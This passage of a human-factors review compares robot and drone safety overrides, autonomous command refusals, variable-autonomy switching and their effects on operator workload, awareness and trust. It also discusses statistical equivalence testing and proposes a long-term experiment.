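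The collision-avoidance pilot therefore only partly countermanded the participant. It used control barrier functions to change the route but not the destination, without first giving a warning or asking a question. Under the definitions used here, that is a graded intervention that limits a command. The collaborative pilot came closer to an override because it could refuse a command outright, but it did not do so to avoid danger.

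Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues compare the waypoint and collision-avoidance pilots in more detail in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. They mention 28 recruits, but their percentages fit 27, so both papers appear to describe the same experiment and aren't independent evidence.

At the easy level, the aircraft took almost no damage with either pilot. At the hard level, collision avoidance kept damage low, while damage rose with the waypoint pilot. Missions took longer with collision avoidance, because a detour takes time. To weigh one against the other, Agbeyibor and colleagues computed a score from damage *D* and time *T*, each divided by the highest value any participant recorded:

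score = 1 − ½(*D*/*D*max + *T*/*T*max).

Collision avoidance did better on this score, but the result depends on weighting damage and mission time equally. If it cut damage from 40% of the maximum to zero and raised mission time from 60% of the maximum to 80%, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If time counted twice as much as damage, the two designs would tie at 0.47. Some might choose those weights for a cheap drone on an urgent search, but few would for an aircraft with people on board.

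Scores were also more consistent with collision avoidance. At the hard level, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for the waypoint pilot. This measure excludes the top and bottom quarters of the scores, which included the most worrying runs. The AI pilot had to find a single command that was safe with respect to every ship at once, and sometimes none existed when ships closed in from several sides. The pilot then flew on toward a weapon zone without any warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute five of the unusually high damage scores to these failures and left five even more extreme values off their plot.

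During these silent failures, participants didn't know that the machine had stopped protecting them, whereas the operator at the trench doesn't know why it has intervened. A robot with a safety override needs to signal both the reason for an intervention and any loss of protection.

### What the participants knew, and what frustrated them

Participants seemed less aware of events when the AI pilot avoided danger by itself. After each run, they answered one question about what had happened. At the hard level, 19 of 27 people (70.3%) answered correctly with the waypoint pilot, compared with 12 of 27 (44.4%) with collision avoidance. At the easy level, the results did not differ between the two pilots.

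But the questions were not the same. At the hard level with the waypoint pilot, one question was how many red targets had appeared, and an answer within one of the true number counted as correct. With collision avoidance, a question was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. A person can count targets while classifying them but needs a picture of the whole map to compare its quarters, so some of the gap could be a difference in difficulty. The eye-tracking data can't rule this out. Participants looked at the control station equally often with both pilots, so if they did know less with collision avoidance, it wasn't because they had looked away.

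At the hard level, participants gave the most correct answers with the search-optimisation pilot, whose suggestions they were asked to judge. This fits the Army result that people understand more when they take part in the decision, but the support is weak because the questions have the same problem.

Higher difficulty raised the average NASA-TLX ratings for mental demand by 9.9 points, for effort by 11.5 and for frustration by 13.1. The choice of AI pilot made much less difference. Average mental demand was lowest with collision avoidance, but of these three ratings, only frustration differed significantly between the four pilots. It was highest with the collaborative pilot, which refused requests without explaining why. In interviews, participants blamed the hidden reasoning more than the refusals. They also clicked on the map most often with this pilot, presumably to retry refused requests,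 but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

The same people hardly minded when the collision-avoidance pilot changed their route. Both pilots limited what a click could do, but the collision-avoidance pilot still took participants to the place they had chosen and showed them the route. If a robot had a route around a trench, it could similarly stop and then draw that route to the point the operator was driving toward.

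Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, at the end, so it didn't measure their trust in each pilot separately. In the interviews, they said collision avoidance increased their trust, and those who experienced one of its failures said their trust fell. Most said they would let such a pilot handle general navigation in real life but would hesitate to rely on it close to enemy ships, which was a fairly accurate judgment of its abilities.

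Agbeyibor and colleagues also checked whether people who felt better about the teamwork flew better missions. They found no clear relation between trust, awareness or self-rated performance and mission damage or duration. With 27 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

### A refusal close to a deadline

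In an older experiment, the robot refused commands in order to save the mission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), had ten students play explorers on another planet. The students looked for boxes that stood for rocks and solved a multiplication problem in each. Meanwhile, they directed a robot by voice to a place with a good signal, from which it had to send their results before four minutes were up. If it failed, the run counted for nothing.

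In one version, the robot only followed orders. In the other, it weighed obedience against its other goals. The priority of a goal was its importance multiplied by its urgency, and the urgency of sending the data rose steadily with time. With Schermerhorn and Scheutz's values, obeying had a constant priority of 1,200 × 0.5 = 600. After *t* seconds, sending the data had a priority of

1,600 × 0.46 × *t*/240,

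which passes 600 after about 196 seconds. From then on, the robot began the transmission by itself and turned down commands that conflicted with it. It started looking for a good signal earlier, at 150 seconds. When it changed goals it announced this, and when it refused a command it apologised and gave the reason.

Each student did three runs with each version. On average, the independent robot got the data out in 2.6 of the three runs and the obedient one in 0.8. Students gave the independent robot an average of 54 commands, compared with 80 for the obedient one. They finished 6.4 problems with either robot, but got 4.5 right with the independent robot and 3.5 with the obedient one. That gain could be due to chance (*p* = .08), though it would make sense if the students had more attention left for the problems.

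A robot can refuse a command without the operator resenting it or remembering it as disobedience. Nine of the ten students gave a command that the robot refused, but when asked whether each robot had seemed to disobey, they rated the independent one at 4.6 out of 9 and the obedient one at 4.7. They also found the independent robot more helpful and more like a teammate.

However, conditions were favourable because the robot was always right and explained its refusal immediately, and the students had been told about the deadline and heard the time every 30 seconds. They could therefore see at once why the robot refused, whereas an operator who sees only level ground cannot see the reason for an override. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further version in which the robot's independent decisions would harm the mission. This would be equivalent to a false override and would test people's patience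 better.

### When the robot may switch modes

Researchers in teleoperation have also studied whether the operator or the robot should decide when to switch between manual and automatic driving. Most of these switches are unrelated to danger, but a robot that takes over because the operator is making slow progress still imposes a takeover, so the effects on the operator are worth comparing.

*I call shotgun!* studied more than 100 novices who searched a real environment with a robot. Teams did better when the robot drove and the person helped than when the person drove and the robot helped. They did best when the person concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions. Letting the robot drive can therefore help the mission, at least for beginners.

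*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, by Manolis Chiou and colleagues, describes two experiments in which a control program could also make the switch. The program compared the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would reach. To avoid reacting to every brief pause, it smoothed the shortfall:

new error = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous error.

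An error of about 0.07 m/s was large enough to trigger a switch. If the robot makes no progress, the shortfall is at its maximum of 0.1 m/s, and the smoothed error after *n* readings is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the 20th reading. At ten readings a second, the switch would take two seconds, during which a robot at 2 m/s covers 4 m. That delay is useful for detecting a struggling operator but would be too long to keep a robot from driving into a trench.

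Chiou and colleagues chose these values by replaying an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch, and looking for the settings that best matched when they switched. The program therefore tends to take over at about the time an operator might have handed over control anyway. This may make its takeovers easier to accept than an override, which comes when the operator wants to continue.

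The first experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. In one part of the maze, artificial noise in the range sensor hampered the automatic driving. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects while driving. When both the operator and the program could switch between manual and automatic driving, the team did better at navigation and the picture task than when only the operator could switch. The operator's workload was also lower.

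The second experiment, which used a real robot in a more realistic setting, exposed the design's weaknesses. The program took too little of the situation into account to switch at the right times, and the operator and the program sometimes undid each other's choices. A design that works well in a simplified simulation can thus create the same conflict over control as the robot that turned for home in Toulouse.

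The benefit may also depend on the task. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) found that teams performed equally well in pure navigation whether or not the robot could also switch the level of autonomy. Operators improved with practice at both driving and the second task. This complicates any comparison in which operators try one design after another, because practice with the earlier design improves their performance with the later one.

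*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* measured what the operator knows after a switch, which the results above do not show. Operators in a simulated office alternated between driving a robot and monitoring it while they worked on another task. Robot-initiated switching made the work more efficient and less demanding but left operators less aware of the situation. The operators rated their own awareness, so they evidently noticed the loss, which is better than mistakenly believing they understood the scene.

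This agrees with the Army study's finding that people know more about what is going on when they make the switch themselves. The two studies differ on workload, since the aviators reported the same load whether they or the program made the switch. This is possibly because the Army program pointed out a suitable moment even when it left the decision to the aviator. An operator who has to choose the moment without help must keep judging whether it has come, which takes effort. If this explanation is right, a prompt from the robot could preserve much of the awareness without the extra work, provided there is time for one.

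### The results side by side

The table includes two driving-simulator comparisons from earlier because, in both, an override and a graded intervention responded to the same dangers. A dash means there is no result to report for that comparison.

| Comparison | Trigger | Who decides | Participants | Mission result | Awareness | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues: override or gradual correction | Predicted loss of safety | Machine in both | 83 drivers, including a group without help | No significant difference in collisions or leaving the track | — | — | More satisfaction and sense of control with gradual correction |
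| Muslim and Itoh: hard override or adaptive system | Car in the next lane | Machine, or driver and machine depending on the hazard | 10 drivers per system | 0 or 5 collisions in 40 cases | — | — | Higher with adaptive system |
| Vogl and colleagues: imposed or agreed takeover | Predicted workload | Machine or operator | 24 aviators | Radio task better with agreed takeovers, other tasks similar | With agreed takeovers, better comprehension but worse perception | No significant difference | Less monitoring with agreed takeovers, similar questionnaire answers |
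| Agbeyibor and colleagues: collision avoidance or none | Weapon zone on the route | Operator picks the destination, machine may change the route | 27 people, mostly non-pilots | Less damage, longer missions | Fewer correct answers at the hard level, but to different questions | Lowest average mental demand, not significant | Raised by the feature, lowered by its failures, according to interviews |
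| Schermerhorn and Scheutz: robot that may refuse or one that obeys | Approaching deadline | Machine, with a stated reason | 10 students | Data sent in 2.6 or 0.8 of 3 runs | — | About a third fewer commands with the robot that may refuse | Robot that may refuse rated more helpful |
| *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*: robot or operator switches | Need to change driving mode | Robot or operator | Operators in a simulated office | More efficient when the robot switches | Worse when the robot switches | Lower when the robot switches | — |
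| Chiou and colleagues, simulated robot: both or only the operator may switch | Slow progress toward the goal | Either side, or operator alone | Operators in a simulated maze | Better navigation when both may switch | — | Lower when both may switch | — |

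## Why equal mission results can hide costs to the operator

In several of these comparisons, the mission results hardly differed but the operators' experience did. The racing drivers in Oh and colleagues' study left the track about as often with the abrupt override as with gradual correction, but felt less in control with the override. This difference can still matter, because a mission result doesn't show how hard the operator worked for it or how well she would cope if the machine failed.

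### Working harder for the same result

Operators protect the main task first. If an unexplained stop delays the driver at the trench by 20 seconds, she can still finish the mission on time by driving faster afterwards or checking the battery less often.

The psychologist Robert Hockey described how people keep up their performance under stress in his compensatory control model. According to *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, people run a well-learned task almost automatically while stress is low. When the demands exceed what this automatic control can handle, a higher level of control takes over and may draw on extra effort to maintain performance. Effort is limited, so this works only for a while. In the meantime, Hockey expected *latent decrements*, which are losses outside the main task. People neglect things at the edge of their attention and fall back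 on rules of thumb, and their mood or teamwork may suffer. According to *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, they keep up performance at the expense of comfort and good mood. An experiment that records only the main task therefore measures the performance operators protect most and can miss these costs.

A total score can also hide a brief drop in performance. In *Fatigue-Related Effects in the Process of Task Interruption on Working Memory*, the experimenters interrupted people's work on a task, either by giving them another task or by suspending the work. People did worse on the trials just after an interruption, and the drop was larger when they were tired, but their total score was not significantly lower than without interruptions. The researchers favour the explanation that people briefly tried harder after each interruption. An override also interrupts the operator, so it makes sense to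 analyse the half-minute after each one separately from the rest of the run.

A task can feel harder and go better at the same time, because extra effort improves performance. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, call this a dissociation. In one of their experiments, people steered a cursor to follow a target, and in some conditions an unpleasant tone gave them a reason to stay close. They tracked better with the tone and rated the workload higher.

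*Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (Wickens and Yeh, 1988) explains when performance and felt workload do not change together. Performance depends on how much effort people invest, how efficiently they can use it, and how far their tasks compete for the same mental resources. Felt workload rises with total effort and demands on working memory. After an unexplained stop, the operator at the trench has to keep several possible causes in mind while she tries the controls. On this theory, she could feel a much heavier workload without driving any worse.

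Performance is a poor guide to workload. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reports correlations between NASA-TLX workload scores and ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. Higher workload went with significantly poorer performance on only four of them. In a simulated mission with an unmanned ground vehicle, the correlation was −0.23 for detecting changes and −0.02 for detecting threats. Even at −0.23, workload scores account for only about 5% of the variation in change detection among the 150 participants. These correlations compare different people, and the link may be stronger within the same person over time.

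### Awareness that matters only when the machine fails

As long as the robot stops at every edge, an operator who no longer watches for edges does as well as one who still does. The operator's loss of awareness affects the mission only when the robot misses an edge.

Researchers call the general pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying "the higher the trees, the harder they fall". Onnasch and colleagues found it in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but operators knew less about the situation and did worse when they had to return to manual control. Some experiments have found exceptions.

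Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested the effect with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and send one higher. For half the students, the computer highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the computer moved one of the aircraft itself and logged the move. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the student then had to notice and resolve without help.

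Students whose computer acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts it missed. They also trusted the computer more, although it missed just as many conflicts. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved, or in their routine work of accepting aircraft and handing them on, which nearly everyone did without error. Anyone who looked only at this routine work would have judged the two designs equal.

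Even with the extra 12 seconds, there was usually enough time to keep the aircraft apart. On a building site there might not be, because a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 24 metres in that time. However, neither version blocked a student's command, and Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, so the experiment shows that recovery was slower but not why.

In the same experiment, students rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point by which a student's recent ratings exceeded her own average, her odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolves 80% of them would resolve about 70% when her ratings were one point above average. An earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, so the figure is uncertain. If it holds up, the extra effort that keeps routine results steady may leave operators less able to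 deal with a failure.

Ordinary trials rarely include enough override failures to reveal differences in how well operators recover from them. Suppose two override designs each miss 1% of hazards, but operators recover from 90% of the misses with one design and only 60% with the other. A robot is lost each time they don't recover.

| | 30 hazards | 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 0.3 | 10 |
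| Expected losses with 90% recovery | 0.03 | 1 |
| Expected losses with 60% recovery | 0.12 | 4 |
| Chance of no losses with 90% recovery | 97% | 37% |
| Chance of no losses with 60% recovery | 89% | 2% |

In the long run, one design loses four times as many robots as the other. But if a trial tests each design on 30 hazards, there is an 86% chance that neither loses any.

### A high score and a wrong target

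Even when a disaster happens during a trial, the average score may hide it. A design that scores 950 points in 99 missions and zero in one, because it destroyed something it should have protected, averages 940.5 and so ranks above a design that scores 940 every time.

Something like this may have happened in a drone experiment at MIT. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones with one of four kinds of help:

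- The *manual* version listed targets and times in a table.
- The *timeline* version showed the same information as coloured bars.
- The *advice* version also marked busy periods ahead and suggested how to spread the work.
- The *veto* version had the timeline too, but it armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator stopped it, with up to 30 seconds' notice.

The veto version had the highest scores, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. Its users also understood the current situation best, according to a scale based on what operators did. Yet they answered questions from a simulated commander no faster than people with the manual version, which suggests they had no more spare capacity. Mitchell and colleagues think they had to work harder mentally to keep up with drones they were no longer directing. NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly among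 the four versions.

During the missions, messages withdrew some targets, and operators sometimes let a drone fire on one anyway. In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues single out the veto version for these errors and attribute them to complacency, but the detailed results are less clear. Operators made only eight such errors in all. Those with the manual version made the most, and those with the veto version made more than those with the timeline or advice. With three people per version, differences this small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.878).

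The study therefore can't establish that a veto design causes more wrong strikes, but it does show why researchers should report disasters separately from the mission score. That score included a heavy penalty for hitting a withdrawn target, and the veto version still came first. Few commanders would accept an attack on friendly forces in return for more enemy targets hit on time.

### Missions that are too easy

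In Mitchell and colleagues' study, each operator flew one quiet session with seven changes of plan and one busy session with 13. Scores did not differ significantly between the four versions in the quiet session, but in the busy one, people with the advice version did significantly worse than those with the veto version. They spent so much time trying to reschedule distant targets that they neglected the drones' immediate needs. This is also a caution for designers of graded interventions, because early information can become a burden.

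Matthews and colleagues give a general reason why easy missions can make designs look equal. When a task is easy, people can take on extra load and still do nearly as well as possible. When it is extremely hard, they do badly whatever the load. We can expect more workload to worsen performance only between these extremes.

Lost awareness did affect the drone missions. Across all four versions, it accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. The correlation between this waiting time and the mission score was −0.89, so operators whose drones waited longest because of lost awareness tended to score lowest. If a test is demanding enough, the mission result can therefore reflect some of the otherwise hidden effects on the operator.

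A coarse measure of success can hide differences between designs, just as an easy mission can. Suppose a search counts as successful if the robot returns within 30 minutes. If operators need 20 minutes with one design and 27 with the other, both have a success rate of 100%. But if a problem added five minutes to the search, only the slower design would exceed the limit.

### Costs that come later

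Some costs appear only after a trial is over. A short trial might not have revealed that some F-16 pilots would switch off their automatic pull-up. If each false override leads 2% of the operators who still use the function to switch it off, 98% still have its protection after one false override and about 67% after 20.

An operator whose robot always brakes for her gets little practice at judging when to brake, so her skill could slowly fade. She may not notice until a sensor fails or she has to drive an older robot without automatic braking.

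Fatigue can also make a tolerable effort harmful. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews experiments in which attention declined after 20 minutes to two and a half hours of continuous work. People also became worse at switching between tasks in sessions of one to three hours. An override forces the operator to switch from driving to finding out why the robot has stopped. A ten-minute test can't show whether the operator takes longer to deal with the twentieth stop of a shift than the first.

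In another study they review, professional train drivers each drove two simulated eight-hour shifts. When moderately tired, they more often took unnecessary actions, such as braking too much, and when extremely tired, they more often failed to act. A design that relies on the operator to respond to a warning is most at risk when the operator is extremely tired. Hinss and colleagues also describe *alert fatigue*, in which people who hear many safety alerts stop reacting to them. Long sessions could therefore weaken the case for graded interventions as well as for immediate overrides.

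### "No significant difference" is not equality

Suppose operators complete 22 of 24 missions with a graded design and 21 of 24 with an immediate override. The success rates are 91.7% and 87.5%, and the difference of 4.2 percentage points is far from significant. To see what the data can rule out, one needs the standard error of the difference:

√(0.917 × 0.083/24 + 0.875 × 0.125/24) ≈ 0.088.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, to each side of the estimate. The graded design could therefore be anywhere from roughly 13 points worse than the override to 21 points better, and 24 missions with each are too few to tell which is better.

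Researchers who want to show that two designs are practically equal need an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test the claim that the graded design is worse by at least the margin and the claim that it is better by at least the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they count the designs as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from about −10 to +19, so the designs fail the test with a margin of 5 points, or even 15.

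Showing that two designs have equivalent success rates within a narrow margin requires a large experiment. If both designs really succeed 90% of the time, researchers need about 155 missions with each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 620 with each for a margin of 5 points. With thousands of missions, a difference of one point could be statistically significant and still lie well inside the 5-point margin.

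The margin can't be calculated from a formula, because it depends on how serious a failure would be. A margin of five percentage points would allow 50 more failed missions in every 1,000. That may be acceptable if a failure means a second trip across the site, but not if it means the robot ends up at the bottom of a trench.

Oh and colleagues found no significant difference in collisions between two driving systems, but this doesn't establish that the systems are equally safe. Similarly, finding no significant difference in workload or trust doesn't establish that the systems are equal in those respects.

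### A null result from NASA

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues report in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* that pilots' post-run ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly between runs with and without a software assistant. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The assistant displayed a risk score and recommended an action, such as sending a drone home, when the risk reached a set level. The pilot decided what to do.

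In some runs, one drone's battery drained unusually fast. Only two of the ten pilots did anything about it without the assistant, but all ten did when they had it. In other runs, bad weather affected all four drones, and five pilots responded without the assistant, compared with all ten when they had it.

The battery result is unlikely to be chance, even with so few pilots. Eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, all eight would differ in the same direction in about one in 128 such experiments.

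The awareness ratings after each run do not show this. They averaged 27.25 out of a possible 46 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, although most pilots had overlooked a failing battery in one of their unassisted runs. Pilots also answered a more direct question, once for each version, about whether the control station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events. Their answers averaged 4.7 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.0 without it, a significant difference.

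The average response times understate the assistant's benefit because they leave out pilots who did not respond. Without the assistant, the two pilots who acted on the battery took an average of 77.5 seconds, and the other eight never acted.

Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory and interpret its null result cautiously. They note that workload did not differ between the easy and hard events either, so the hard event was probably not hard enough. They also suspect that the awareness questionnaire is not sensitive enough, and they can't tell whether pilots were rating their trust in the assistant or in the whole control station.

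The assistant only advised, so the study provides no direct evidence about overrides. It is still a useful warning because it shows the reverse of the usual problem. The pilots' actions differed, but the ratings after each run were nearly equal, so a researcher who relied on those ratings alone would have missed the assistant's main benefit.

### When equal results are enough

A designer could reasonably argue that a cost to the operator isn't worth worrying about if it never affects a mission. If two designs still give equal results after a year of long shifts and sensor failures, most of the hidden costs have had a chance to affect those results. A three-point rise in the operators' workload scores may then not matter.

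A higher workload score can even accompany an improvement. Yeh and Wickens gave people a display that predicted where their cursor was heading. Tracking improved a great deal, but the workload ratings did not fully reflect the benefit, probably because people now had a second thing to watch. A designer who relied on the ratings alone would have undervalued the display.

Matthews and colleagues describe an operational view of workload, in which a workload score is useful only if it predicts something important, such as errors. This view supports the designer's reply, because a small rise in the score that predicts nothing important would be no reason to change the design.

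The reply is weak because it depends on long-term evidence, which short trials can't provide, and because it covers only effects on the mission. Matthews and colleagues cite research suggesting that excessive workload can contribute to chronic fatigue. If two robots do the job equally well, an employer has good reason to choose the one that leaves operators less tired.

### A test that could settle it

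The missing experiment would compare two simulated robots that differ only in whether they warn the operator before stopping. Both would use the same danger test, stop at the same distance from the edge of a trench and show the same message afterwards. The site would contain trenches, and puddles to cause false overrides. Thirty-two operators would drive each robot in six two-hour sessions over several weeks.

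In one of the later sessions, the robot would fail without warning to react to a hole. An attentive operator must be able to see the hole on her screen in time to stop, which rules out the trench with the hidden edge. With one such failure per operator, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recovery from 90% to 60%. Waiting for 32 natural misses at a rate of 1% would require about 3,200 hazards for each robot.

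Only the first failure is a real surprise, so the researchers should analyse it separately from later ones. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the automation missed about one in five of the conflicts the students faced. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct stops may well react more slowly to a failure than those students did.

The researchers would use SAGAT freezes after some overrides to test whether operators knew why the robot had stopped, how much battery was left and which commands would work next. Operators would get the same questions with both robots, unlike the participants in the Georgia Tech flight simulator. Freezes at similar moments without an override would provide a baseline. After other overrides, the task would continue without a freeze so that the researchers could measure how long operators took to start driving again.

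Operators would also respond to lights as a secondary task, and some of the lights would come on in the half-minute after an override. Matthews and colleagues note that reaction times in such a task can reveal extra load even when performance on the main task stays stable.

The repeated sessions would show whether trust and skill change. In the last two sessions, operators could switch the safety function off, and the log would record how many did and where. Comparing short drives without the function at the start and end of the experiment would show whether the operators' own braking had become worse.

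The researchers would publish their equivalence margins before the first session. With four missions per session, each robot would complete 768 missions. Missions by the same person tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between them were 0.05, the 768 missions would provide as much information as about 360 independent ones, which is enough to test for equivalence in mission success within 7 percentage points, but not within 5.

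Thirty-two operators per robot are enough to detect a large drop in recovery, but showing that recovery is equal to within 10 points would take about 155 per robot. A drop from 90% to 60% would still allow an estimate of the hidden harm. If the override misses one hazard in 100, that drop would mean three more lost robots for every 1,000 hazards.
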